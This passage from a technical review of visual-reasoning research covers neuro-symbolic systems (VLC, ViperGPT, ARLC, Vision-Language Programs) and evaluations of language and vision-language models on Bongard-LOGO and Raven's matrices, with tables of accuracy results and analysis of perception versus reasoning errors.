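Prism did no better than chance on XOR even at three digits, where the VLM had read 97 per cent of the images correctly. The fault was in the language model, which was prompted to output only "True" or "False". This probably handicapped it, because language models can find it hard to combine a row of items without writing out the steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, gave Qwen3 models the starting orientation of an object and a row of rotations, and asked which of 60 orientations it ended in. With four rotations, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62 per cent of the time when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3 per cent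 at any length. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for parity, which is XOR over a row of digits. It derives a bound on the error that grows exponentially with length when the network answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes out the steps. Prism might have done much better on XOR if its language model had been allowed to write out its reasoning, so the table probably understates what a language model can do as the reasoner.

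ViperGPT also runs an exact program, and the programs GPT-4o wrote for it were correct on all three tasks. Its results differ from VLC's because it detects each object and asks about it separately, while VLC asks a single question about the whole image. On the shape rule, ViperGPT did slightly better than VLC with three objects and with five (91.18 against 89.97 per cent), but worse with seven. On sums, its detector failed to find the individual digits, so the correct program received the wrong input. ViperGPT was also slower, taking 3,605 seconds on the test images for the three-object shape rule, compared with 452 for VLC and 50 for the fine-tuned model.

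### How many errors reach the answer

VLC's circuit makes no mistakes, so its accuracy should follow from how well the VLM recognises the objects. Chen and colleagues measure recognition by concept accuracy, the share of images in which every object is recognised correctly. They say task accuracy can't fall below concept accuracy, because an image whose concepts are all correct always gets the correct answer. That holds only if a single wrong digit makes the whole image count as wrong.

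Suppose the VLM reads each digit correctly with probability p, independently of the others. All n digits are then right with probability pⁿ. XOR is more forgiving, because misreading a digit reverses the answer and misreading another reverses it back. The answer is right whenever the number of misread digits is even, and adding up those cases gives

Pr(XOR is right) = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

The concept accuracy for each length implies a value of p, and this formula then predicts the XOR score:

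| Digits | All digits right | Implied p | Predicted XOR score | Reported XOR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.10 | 0.990 | 97.1 | 97.37 |
| 5 | 64.50 | 0.916 | 69.9 | 72.78 |
| 7 | 48.76 | 0.902 | 60.9 | 60.31 |

The predictions come within three points of the measured accuracy, so recognition errors explain VLC's decline on XOR. If a VLM reads 90 per cent of digits correctly, applying the exact XOR rule to seven digits is only about ten points more accurate than guessing. At 99 per cent per digit, the formula gives 93 per cent accuracy.

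The table also shows that VLC can answer correctly even when the VLM misreads the image. At seven digits, the VLM misread something in 51 per cent of the images, and VLC still answered more than a fifth of those correctly. The list of digits behind each of those correct answers contains a mistake.

The rule determines how often misread concepts still give a correct answer. In addition they almost never do, because the errors have to cancel exactly, as when an 8 is read as a 9 and the 5 below it as a 4. On three-digit sums, concept accuracy was 54.49 per cent and task accuracy was 54.62 per cent.

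Most recognition errors don't change the answer under the shape rule. If an image contains a red and a blue square as well as a red and a yellow circle, it breaks the rule twice, and misreading one object usually leaves the answer at "false". With seven objects, the VLM got every object right in only 62.43 per cent of images, yet VLC scored 92.21 per cent. Recognition was worse than with five objects (72.97 per cent), but VLC's score went up because the extra objects made the answer more tolerant of errors. Misreadings matter more in images that obey the rule, because one wrong colour can be enough to change the answer to "false".

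The formulas are only a rough guide, because errors aren't independent. On sums, the implied p is about 0.90 for three-digit numbers and 0.95 for five- and seven-digit numbers. Longer numbers are unlikely to have digits that are easier to read, so the errors probably cluster, with the VLM misreading the layout of some images completely and reading others without error.

Chen and colleagues also tested the circuit without a VLM. They took the true concepts for each image, corrupted them at random with increasing probability, and ran the circuit on the result. With no corruption, every answer was right. Answer accuracy fell as corruption increased, but never below concept accuracy.

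### Fine-tuning on recognition alone

If recognition is the weak part, training can target it directly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM again on three-object images, this time with the digits, shapes and colours as labels instead of the answers, and put it back into VLC. The table compares the two uses of fine-tuning on seven-object images.

| System, seven objects | Sum | XOR | Shape rule |
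|---|---|---|---|
| VLM fine-tuned on answers | 1.35 | 51.95 | 57.76 |
| VLC | 52.06 | 60.31 | 92.21 |
| VLC with VLM fine-tuned on concepts | 53.07 | 83.77 | 97.37 |

The model trained on answers scored 51.95 per cent on XOR, and perception can't explain that score. After training on concepts, the same network read all seven binary digits correctly in 74.90 per cent of images. The network could recognise the digits, but training on answers hadn't taught it to combine seven of them.

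Training on concepts has an advantage that the table doesn't show, since a list of three digits gives the network more information than a single answer. But concepts take more work to label outside generated images, and training on them doesn't solve the problem of larger images. On sums, the share of images with every digit right rose from 54.49 to 86.46 per cent at three digits per row, but only from 52.06 to 53.07 at seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features used for recognition are more stable than those used for reasoning when the images change. Their XOR and shape results support this, but the long sums are an exception.

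Whether fine-tuning on answers teaches the rule also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with InternVL3.5-8B, the fine-tuned model scored 95.30 per cent on the shape rule at five objects and 97.67 at seven, close to VLC's 97.77 and 97.97. It seems to have learned the shape rule or a close approximation. On XOR it still fell from 99.90 per cent at three digits to 47.87 and 53.57, while VLC with the same VLM scored 95.37 and 87.43. On seven-digit sums the fine-tuned model scored 13.47 and VLC 78.70. Answer-only training failed to teach XOR in both experiments, but the results for the shape rule differed.

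Changing how the objects looked, while keeping their number at three, was less of a problem. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 99.43 per cent on XOR when the digits were red and 99.70 when they were tilted by ten degrees. On the shape rule, it fell from 99.97 per cent to 79.83 with colours missing from the training images and 72.88 with shapes missing from them. VLC with its concept-trained VLM scored 98.11 on the new colours but only 80.62 on the new shapes. An exact rule about shapes can't help much if the VLM can't reliably name them.

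A larger model improves recognition more dependably than reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested VLMs of 3 to 32 billion parameters on inputs with five objects. When the VLMs answered directly, the larger ones did better on sums and shapes but stayed near 50 per cent on XOR. Within VLC, going from 3 to 32 billion parameters raised concept accuracy by 13 per cent on sums, 19 per cent on XOR and 58 per cent on the shape rule, and task accuracy rose with it. Prism also did better on sums and shapes with a larger language model, but it gained only 2 per cent on XOR.

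### Who writes the rule

VLC uses handwritten formulas, and every task needs its own circuit. Chen and colleagues tried having Qwen2.5-7B write the formulas from plain-English descriptions, with five wordings per task. They measured how often the formulas compiled and, for those that did, the share of possible inputs on which they agreed with the true rule.

| Task (three objects) | Formulas that compile | Agreement with the true rule |
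|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 80.00% |
| Shape rule | 80% | 45.31% |
| Sum | 40% | 0.49% |

This result is poor, but the model was small and the format was demanding. Writing addition as Boolean formulas requires knowing how a binary adder works, whereas in Python it takes only a plus sign. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for all three tasks when ViperGPT used it. Since Python does as well as a circuit here, a capable language model could probably supply the rule for tasks like these. CodeLlama-13B, a code model tried in the same role, wrote incorrect programs for sums and shapes and scored almost zero on sums.

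Recognition is the harder limit to overcome when the rules are more realistic. Chen and colleagues also used rsbench's driving images, which have 21 yes-or-no concepts. Traffic rules determine which of four actions (forward, stop, left and right) are safe, and an answer counts only if all four are right. Before fine-tuning, the VLM never got all 21 concepts right in any image. Afterwards it did so in 37.33 per cent of the ordinary test images and 31.92 per cent of images with combinations of actions held out of training. If errors are independent, getting all 21 right 37 per cent of the time requires about 95 per cent accuracy on each concept. VLC with the fine-tuned VLM beat the other systems (Prism scored 15.64 and 17.08 per cent), but it is still too inaccurate for real driving.

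### Frontier models on similar tasks

Chen and colleagues tested no VLM larger than 32 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a test of their three tasks on the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest match is by Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*. They scattered switches marked 0 or 1 over an image and asked whether the number of 1s was odd. They trained models on images with 2 to 10 switches and tested them on images with up to 20.

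Madan and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B did well within the training range and declined sharply beyond it. This model wrote out its steps, including where to look next, so the decline weakens the idea that Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model failed only because it had to answer at once. Madan and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to find every switch, list the digits and then compute the parity. Both got worse as the images grew. Often they missed a switch, which an exact rule can't repair. In other cases they seemed to have the digits but lost track of the state, which a circuit would prevent. Madan and colleagues don't report how often each error happened, so we can't tell from their results how much a circuit would have helped.

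A neural network can also learn to go beyond the training range if it has to work in small steps. Madan and colleagues trained a recurrent network that receives one small, sharp crop at a time, together with a blurred view of the surroundings, and updates its memory after each crop. It kept its high accuracy with up to 20 switches. When the same network processed the whole image in full detail, it lost accuracy beyond ten switches. The training was heavily supervised, with 50,000 demonstrations of where to look and what each switch showed, and the ordinary VLM did much better on a different task, finding one target letter among many others. Still, the result shows that a suitable network trained on suitable steps can, like an explicit symbolic rule, apply the same operation at every length.

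Recognition can also fail just because an image contains more objects. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in images of a Go board. It counted text perfectly up to 99 but failed on boards with 50 or more stones. The model had the number words it needed and couldn't connect them to the unfamiliar images.

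Tests of broader skills suggest that this remains the main problem for stronger models. *AgentVQA* (2026) finds that 71 per cent of the errors Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made in games came from misreading the state of the game, and far fewer from misapplying the rules. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 94 per cent of 8,573 failures by 24 models to visual facts that the model misread or missed, including facts that the scene only implies. Both figures depend on a language model's judgement of what went wrong. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* the judge, Claude Opus 5, received only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, which is weak evidence for the cause of a mistake.

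People make far fewer such mistakes. On the 85 puzzles of *An Exam for Active Observers*, which require looking at the image repeatedly, three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent without tools. If a model misreads images this often, an exact rule would mostly be applied to wrong facts.

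## Bongard drawings and Raven's matrices with the picture replaced by symbols

Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect rule and left the recognition to a VLM. Other researchers have done the reverse with abstract puzzles, giving a language model a perfect symbolic description of every picture and asking it to find the rule. The argument is that a model that fails on the picture but succeeds on the symbols must have misperceived the picture, while a model that fails on both has trouble finding the rule. This only works if the symbols contain exactly what the picture shows, which is hard to arrange.

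### Drawings made by a moving pen

Bongard's hundred puzzles are far too few to train a network on, so *Bongard-LOGO* offers 12,000 similar ones. Each drawing comes from a short program in LOGO, a language in which the user steers a pen around the page. There are only two kinds of stroke, lines and arcs. Every stroke has a style, a length and a turning angle, and the style can be plain, zigzag, or a string of small circles, squares or triangles. The list of strokes is the drawing's action program. This one draws a square with one zigzag side:

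```
line_normal_0.600-0.500, line_zigzag_0.600-0.750, line_normal_0.600-0.750, line_normal_0.600-0.750
```

The last number in each stroke is the turn. A value of 0.5 means straight on, and 0.75 means 90 degrees to the left.

Each problem keeps Bongard's two sets of six drawings, the positives that follow the hidden rule and the negatives that break it, but the solver only has to classify a new drawing. Size, position and rotation never matter. The rules come in three types:

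- **Free-form** (3,600 problems). The rule is a random sequence of two to nine strokes. Every positive repeats the sequence, while a negative may differ in a single stroke, such as a zigzag in place of a straight line.
- **Basic** (4,000). The rule is one or two shapes from a stock of 627 that people designed, such as a fan together with a trapezoid. Stroke style doesn't matter, so a trapezoid made of little circles still counts.
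- **Abstract** (4,400). The rule is one of 25 properties, such as convex, symmetric or "necked", or a pair of them. Very different shapes can share a property.

The solver also has to infer how to interpret the drawings. A figure whose lines cross may count as having four straight lines in one problem and six in another, depending on whether a crossing cuts a line in two.

Twelve people tried 20 problems from each test set. The six who read the instructions carefully did very well, and the six who skimmed them did noticeably worse on abstract problems. In 2020, the best neural network scored 66.3 per cent on free-form problems, 73.3 on basic ones and about 65 on abstract ones; guessing would score 50. First training a network to write out a drawing's action program raised these scores by two to six points.

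### Twelve language models and no pictures

In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave twelve open language models the action programs of all thirteen drawings in a problem, but no images. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and came from the DeepSeek-R1, Gemma, Magistral, Phi-4 and Qwen families. For comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the drawings as images. The test had 2,000 problems, half of them abstract.

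In three other versions, they rewrote the programs as step-by-step English, added the hidden rule to the prompt, or left out the explanation of the task and notation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the 2020 human scores (on different samples of problems) for comparison.

| Solver and input | Free-form | Basic | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people, drawings | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 |
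| Hurried people, drawings | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, drawings | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Twelve language models, programs | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| The same, programs in English | 79.3 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| The same, programs plus the rule | 79.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| The same, programs with little explanation | 77.3 | 67.7 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning alone, programs | 96.2 | 72.6 | 61.3 |

Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, outscored the careful human participants on free-form problems, while the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model scored only 56.2 per cent on them. Every model did poorly on abstract problems, and the best average with programs was 66.3 per cent, from Gemma 3 27B.

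Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that VLMs fail on images mainly because of how they represent a drawing internally, and much less because of weak reasoning. They present the symbolic scores as an upper limit on what current models could do with a good visual front end, since no existing program recovers perfect stroke lists from pixels.

### Does the program give away the answer?

In free-form problems, the action program almost contains the answer, because the rule is a stroke sequence and the program is that sequence written out. The six positives therefore have the same program, and the solver only has to check whether the thirteenth program matches it. A line of code that compares two strings should score close to 100 per cent, whereas a person looking at the drawings has to notice that one edge out of six is zigzag in a figure that is also shrunk and rotated.

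Vaishnav and Tammet ran two controls to test whether the models used the structure of the programs or only which strokes occur in them. In one, they shuffled the order of the strokes in the program the model had to classify. In the other, they randomly assigned the twelve examples to "positive" and "negative". The table shows the average accuracy.

| Programs | Free-form | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 | 68.8 |
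| Strokes of the test drawing shuffled | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Examples dealt at random | 70.6 | 60.1 |

The fall to 58.0 shows that the models' answers depend on stroke order and not merely on the number of strokes, but comparing strings would also depend on order. Shuffling the strokes of a positive drawing makes a different figure that no longer follows the rule, while the answer key still labels it positive. A perfect solver would therefore score about 50 per cent, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 52.6. The small drop on basic problems is the worrying result, because it suggests that the models partly relied on which lengths and angles occurred, regardless of order.

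The result of the random dealing fits the same explanation. Only one deal in 924 leaves none of the six matching programs among the "positives", so a solver that only looks for the test program in that list would be almost unaffected. With random dealing, Phi-4-Reasoning still scored 86.8 per cent on free-form problems. The models also wrongly accepted many negatives. On free-form problems they were right about 98.5 per cent of the positives but only 61.4 per cent of the negatives, probably because a program with one altered stroke looks much like the original.

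Basic problems need a looser match. In Vaishnav and Tammet's printed example, a positive and a negative share one of their two shapes. The eight strokes of that shape have the same lengths and angles in both programs and differ only in style. A solver has to ignore the style words and notice that the other shape's numbers don't match.

In abstract problems, the program doesn't contain the answer. No stroke list includes the word "convex", so the model has to work out the figure from the pen's movements and then judge it. Stating the rule barely changed the average, from 61.0 to 61.1 per cent. But the published prompt for the ordinary programs already contains the line that states the rule, so if Vaishnav and Tammet used it as printed, the two conditions were the same. The prompt for the English versions has no such line, and there the rule raised the average on abstract problems only from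 59.1 to 60.0 per cent. Without the picture, the models often couldn't tell whether the rule held, even with perfect symbols and the rule stated.

An error in the English versions suggests the same thing. In the action programs, each turn comes before its stroke, and tracing the first shape in the printed positive example this way brings the pen exactly back to its starting point. The English puts each turn after its stroke, so a reader who follows it draws a different figure that doesn't close. The square above would become an open hook, because its first two sides would join into one long line. The models still did slightly better with the English on free-form and basic problems, which makes sense if they were comparing descriptions with one another, because a distortion that affects all thirteen alike does no harm. They did slightly worse with the English on abstract problems, where the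 shape itself matters.

### The same model on both sides

The headline gap is also between different models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the drawings and twelve others read the programs. Gemini scored almost exactly 50 per cent on every type, which is suspiciously low for a model of its class, and unreadable replies counted as errors.

Four open models that accept images did better than Gemini on the drawings, averaging 62.6 per cent on free-form problems, 57.1 on basic ones and 57.5 on abstract ones. When the same four received programs for all the drawings plus the image of the test drawing, they averaged 62.4, 55.3 and 58.2. There was no overall gain, partly because the extra image lowered some models' scores. Gemma 3 27B fell from 83.2 to 70.4 per cent on free-form problems when Vaishnav and Tammet added it.

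One of the four, LLaVA-Llama3, scored about 50 per cent whenever it received programs and an image. If it also guessed when given the drawings, the other three averaged about 67 per cent with drawings on free-form problems. They averaged 75 per cent with programs alone. Their gain would then be about 8 points, much less than the 28 in the table.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, kept the model fixed and used no perfect symbols. GPT-4o described each drawing in words, one at a time so that no description could hint at the rule, and then tackled the problem with the descriptions beside the images. On 100 Bongard-LOGO problems its accuracy rose from 62 to 73 per cent. The researchers also read the model's written reasoning for each failure and recorded the earliest step that went wrong:

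| GPT-4o, 100 problems | Images only | Images and its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 73 |
| Misperceived a drawing | 32 | 13 |
| Found the wrong rule or misapplied it | 6 | 14 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the first column, in which 84 per cent of the failures are errors of perception. But their count is biased towards perception errors, because when a model misreads an example, there is no way to tell whether it would also have missed the rule. With 19 fewer perception errors, GPT-4o got 11 more answers right and made 8 more reasoning errors. Once it had described the drawings, about half of its remaining failures were reasoning errors. The count is also reliable only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

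Their strongest evidence for the perception side comes from ACRE, a test in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.0 per cent when it worked from the images and 82.5 per cent when it reasoned from descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o by itself scored 93.0 per cent. So a weak model could reason well enough once it had good descriptions, at least for rules as simple as "the board lights up if this object is on it".

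On the classic Bongard problems, by contrast, Langenfeld and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted 83.5 per cent of the remaining drawings correctly when given the correct rule and some examples. When it had to find the rule itself, it solved 44 of 99 problems, compared with 47 for the average person. Misreading one drawing in six can't easily explain failing more than half the puzzles, so much of the difficulty must lie in coming up with the rule. In one puzzle, a triangle sits on the concave side of an arc. Models coped well with triangles and with concavity in other puzzles, but the system never proposed the combination.

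Langenfeld and colleagues improved on this by having Claude write its own symbols. Claude proposes twelve rules, then writes Python programs that test each one by measuring the drawings. To separate elongated shapes from compact ones, for example, a program computes how circular each shape is. Claude can't guess the cutoff, so a 15-step automatic search finds the value that best sorts the examples. If no program sorts at least 90 per cent of them correctly, Claude judges the drawings in words. This raised the score to 51 problems, below the average of about 63 for the five best people. Programs did better than words on spatial rules and worse on rules that depend on general concepts.

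### Raven's matrices as rows of numbers

In Bongard problems the hard part is deciding what to look at. A Raven's matrix from the I-RAVEN collection settles that in advance. Each of its panels, in the version with one object per panel, has a shape, a size and a colour, and each attribute follows one of four rules along the rows:

| Rule | Example row | How to get the third value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6, 6, 6 | copy the first |
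| Progression | 2, 4, 6 | twice the second minus the first |
| Arithmetic | 8, 2, 6 | first plus second, or first minus second |
| Distribute three | 4, 6, 3 (reordered in each row) | total of another row minus the first two |

The solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight candidates. I-RAVEN corrects a flaw in an earlier collection, RAVEN. Each wrong candidate in RAVEN differs from the right one in one attribute, so a solver could find the answer by choosing the most common shape, size and colour among the candidates, without looking at the matrix.

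*Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues) replaced the panels with numbers giving their true attribute values and tested the language models GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 70B on 500 puzzles. A prompt for colour might contain the rows "8, 2, 6" and "1, 0, 1", followed by the incomplete row "8, 7,". The rule is subtraction, so the answer is 1, but GPT-4 answered 6.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt presented the symbols, even though the information was always perfect. GPT-4 scored 46.8 per cent when it received all three attributes together and chose among the candidates. It scored 74.8 when it predicted the missing values instead and a program picked the closest candidate. Asking about one attribute at a time raised this to 91.4, and a majority vote over seven attempts raised it to 93.2. Similar changes took Llama-3 from 22.8 to 85.0 per cent. Judged by the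 first prompt alone, GPT-4 would have seemed unable to solve Raven's matrices. An early test of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview by another group, cited by Hersche and colleagues, found an accuracy of just 18.00 per cent.

Almost all the remaining errors involved arithmetic. With the best prompts, both models got the constant, progression and distribute-three rules right at least 96 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 scored 73.6 per cent on arithmetic and Llama-3 45.0 per cent. Hersche and colleagues could attribute 32 of GPT-4's 68 wrong values to the model ignoring the earlier rows, for instance by continuing a progression that only the last row suggested.

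### ARLC: rules as sums of vectors

Hersche and colleagues compare the language models with their own neuro-symbolic system, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC). It uses a vector-symbolic architecture, which stores symbols as long vectors and computes on the vectors directly.

ARLC encodes each value as a vector of 1,024 numbers, split into four blocks of 256. Each block contains one 1 and 255 zeros. The vector for the value 1 has its 1s in random positions. In the vector for a value v, each 1 is at v times its position in the vector for 1, wrapping around within the block. An operation called binding adds the positions of the 1s in two vectors, block by block.

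Suppose a vector has just two blocks of ten places, and the vector for 1 has its 1s at places 3 and 7. The vector for 2 has them at 6 and 4, since 14 wraps round to 4, and the vector for 5 has them at 5 and 5. Binding these two vectors adds their places in each block, which gives 1 and 9, since 11 wraps to 1. The vector for 7 has its 1s at the same places, since 21 wraps to 1 and 49 to 9. Binding has therefore added 2 and 5 without looking up either number, and the reverse operation, unbinding, subtracts.

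All four Raven rules can be written as sums and differences, as the table of rules shows. ARLC therefore uses one template for every rule, with six slots for panels to add and six for panels to subtract. Each slot can hold any of seven known panels (two from the row to be completed and five from the other rows) or nothing. ARLC learns a rule by choosing what goes in each slot.

That is a choice among separate options, so it has no gradient, which was also a problem for NS-CL's parser. ARLC instead fills each slot with a weighted mixture of all eight options, with weights that sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted panels match the true ones. With five rules, twelve slots per rule and eight weights per slot, ARLC has 480 parameters to learn, while the networks that Hersche and colleagues list for comparison have 20,000 to 961,000.

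To solve a puzzle, ARLC applies all its rules to the first two rows, where the third value is known. Rules that predict those values well get most of the weight in the final answer. In the example that GPT-4 got wrong, subtraction correctly gives 6 and 1 for the first two rows, so ARLC would answer 8 − 7 = 1.

The same method can handle uncertainty. If a recogniser gives a colour a 70 per cent chance of being 3 and a 30 per cent chance of being 4, ARLC can add the two vectors in those proportions and apply the rule to the mixture in one step, much as NS-CL computes with its soft mask.

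ARLC scored 98.4 per cent on the puzzles with learned rules and 99.6 per cent with hand-written ones. A purely neural network with 961,000 parameters, trained for the task, scored 99.9 per cent, so puzzles of ordinary size don't require explicit rules.

### Longer rows and bigger numbers

Hersche and colleagues then built I-RAVEN-X, with ten panels per row instead of three and values up to 999. The table gives accuracy on whole puzzles and, separately, on values that follow the arithmetic rule. Results for ARLC's learned version are averages over five training runs.

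| | 3 panels, up to 10 values | 10 panels, 50 values | 10 panels, 100 values | 10 panels, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, puzzles | 93.2 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 73.6 | 30.4 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3 70B, puzzles | 85.0 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, arithmetic | 45.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| ARLC, written rules, puzzles | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| ARLC, learned rules, puzzles | 98.6 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 82.8 |
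| ARLC, learned rules, arithmetic | 99.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 95.3 |

ARLC learned its rules for long rows on puzzles with 50 values. Extending it to 1,000 values required a larger set of vectors but no more training, and its accuracy on arithmetic barely dropped. On whole puzzles, however, the learned version's accuracy fell to between 83 and 88 per cent, only four to eight points ahead of GPT-4, so it must have learned some of the other rules badly.

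The comparison favours ARLC. People designed its template around rules of exactly this kind, and the template cannot express a rule such as "the larger of the two". GPT-4's prompt included the instruction "Only return the missing numbers!", so on long rows it had to add or subtract up to nine numbers without writing anything down, the same handicap that probably hurt Prism on XOR. Its score of 8.4 per cent measures how well it does arithmetic without written steps, and doesn't show that it failed to recognise the row as a sum.

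In a follow-up study, Hersche and colleagues tested later models that write out their steps, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, and dropped the assumption of perfect perception. They added irrelevant attributes to the prompts and replaced definite values with probabilities spread over several values. Both changes made the language models considerably worse. These changes matter more for real pictures than the long rows do, because any recogniser that works from pixels will report details irrelevant to the rule and be unsure of some of the relevant ones.

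### Is perception the bottleneck?

A model that solves a puzzle from symbols has shown that it can do the reasoning the encoding leaves to it. For free-form drawings, that reasoning is little more than comparing strings. For Raven's matrices, the encoding has already picked out the three attributes that matter, and using separate prompts also separates them. Success in either case does not prove that poor visual perception is the only thing keeping a model from solving the original puzzle.

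Failure on symbols is just as hard to interpret, because a symbolic version can be harder than the picture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) turned Raven-style matrices into strings of characters and gave them to nine people, who averaged 43.0 per cent with eight options to choose from. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of reasoning would conclude that people reason poorly. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a grid puzzle from ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles, is easy for people to solve as a picture and much harder as rows of digits.

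A more basic objection is that perceiving and reasoning may not be separate stages in puzzles like Bongard's. In a small check, *Bongard-LOGO* (2020) trained the same kind of network only to tell convex shapes from others, using 28,000 labelled drawings, and it classified 97.0 per cent of new ones correctly. The network could therefore detect convexity when the labels specified it. A puzzle doesn't specify which property matters, so a solver that describes each drawing before it has any idea of the rule may leave that property out.

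The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim. Better descriptions of the same puzzles helped GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 a great deal. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found a similar effect without symbols. Doubling the resolution of its images raised scores by 11.3 points on perceptual tasks and by 8.4 points on tasks that combine several rules. Higher resolution doesn't make a rule simpler, so the models had been failing some reasoning tasks because they couldn't make out the images. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) interprets its results differently. Its models did far better on visual puzzles than on abstract questions like those in IQ tests, which it takes as a sign that recognising patterns and discovering rules are independent abilities. But the gap could also arise because one type of question has finer details to see.

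### Late-2026 models

Most of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the version of GPT-4 tested on the Raven's matrices dates from 2023. Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading late-2026 models on Bongard-LOGO, with drawings or with programs, so their progress has to be judged from other tests.

*VRIQ* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on abstract picture puzzles. They averaged 53.1 per cent over five categories, with a range from 34.6 to 72.2. The puzzles are far from solved, though the score doesn't separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in reasoning about them. *An Exam for Active Observers* has 85 puzzles that depend more on careful looking than on clever rules, and GPT-5.5 failed every puzzle in 11 of its 17 categories. Without the images, it solved 2 of the 85, so the few it solved with them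 weren't lucky guesses from the wording.

Newer models with tools see better, at least on classic computer-vision tasks such as outlining objects. *MarrBench* (November 2026) tested models working as agents on such tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2, a difference too small to rank the three. All three traced all 11 glands in one image. Every model tested did worse on real photographs than on generated images, and Gemini scored 40.8 on photographs. Computer-generated line drawings are therefore closer to the images these models see well.

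An agent that can run Python could execute an action program, draw the figure and measure whether it is convex. Vaishnav and Tammet's models had to work this out from text alone, so their 61 per cent on abstract problems is weak evidence of how such an agent would do. The agent would still have to extract the program from the drawing or work without one.

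## Vision-Language Programs: finding the rule from example images

The language models in the Bongard-LOGO experiments received perfect descriptions of the drawings, and ARLC received the true attributes of every panel. A system that starts from photographs has to produce its own descriptions, and the words the hidden rule will need are not known in advance. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained VLM to choose the words and describe the images, then look for the rule with an ordinary search. Their system, Vision-Language Programs (VLP), needs no training.

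ViperGPT and NePTune also run programs on a VLM's output, but they generate each program from a question. VLP gets only labelled images, typically six positives that follow a rule and six negatives that break it, and must return a program that decides whether any new image follows the rule. An earlier system from some of the same researchers did this too, but it relied on object detectors made for one kind of image.

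### Where the words come from

The VLM receives all the example images together and lists notable objects, especially those that appear in only some of the images. Two further prompts ask for the properties and actions of those objects. People set the length of each list, such as ten objects, ten properties and three actions for everyday photographs. For pictures of birthday parties, the lists might include the objects "birthday cake", "candles" and "person", the properties "colorful" and "lit", and the action "blow".

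The VLM then goes through the images one at a time and notes what each contains, using only the words on its lists. For one picture, the function `get_objects` might return

```
[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]
```

which records a cake and some colourful candles. Another function, `get_actions`, does the same for actions and the things involved in them. The rest of the DSL consists of exact functions that work on these lists:

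| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `exists_object(list, candles)` | true if the list contains candles |
| `exists_object_with_property(list, candles, lit)` | true if the list describes candles as lit |
| `exists_action_with_object(list, holding, surfboard)` | true if someone is holding a surfboard |
| `count_object_in_img(list, candles)` | how many candles the list contains |
| `and`, `or`, `xor`, `not` | a combination of true and false values |
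| `gt?`, `eq?` | whether one number is greater than or equal to another |

In the last row, `gt?` means "greater than" and `eq?` means "equal". The VLM supplies VLP's vocabulary, but people choose the functions for each test, which determines what form a rule can take. They left out counting, number comparison and `xor` where the rules seemed too simple to need them.

### A grammar, weights and a ten-second search

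A grammar spells out which programs the DSL allows. Each function and each word contributes one line to it:

```
bool   → and(bool, bool)
bool   → exists_object(list, object)
list   → get_objects(IMG)
object → birthday cake
```

The search starts from `bool`, because the program has to answer yes or no, and keeps replacing each type with one of its options until only functions and words are left. In every program built this way, each function gets inputs of the right type, so VLP avoids the invalid code that ViperGPT's language model sometimes wrote.

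Even thirty words allow an enormous number of programs, so the search tries promising words first. The weight of a word e is

w(e) = (n_pos / N_pos) × n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg)

where N_pos is the number of positive images, and n_pos and n_neg count how often the word occurs in positive and negative images. The first factor is high for a word that fits most positives, and the second for a word that seldom occurs in negatives. A word that never occurs in a positive gets 0.01, so that the search can still use it after a "not". Here are three words with invented counts:

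| Word | Positives (of 6) | Negatives (of 6) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| birthday cake | 6 | 1 | 1 × 6/7 = 0.86 |
| candles | 6 | 3 | 1 × 6/9 = 0.67 |
| person | 1 | 1 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.08 |

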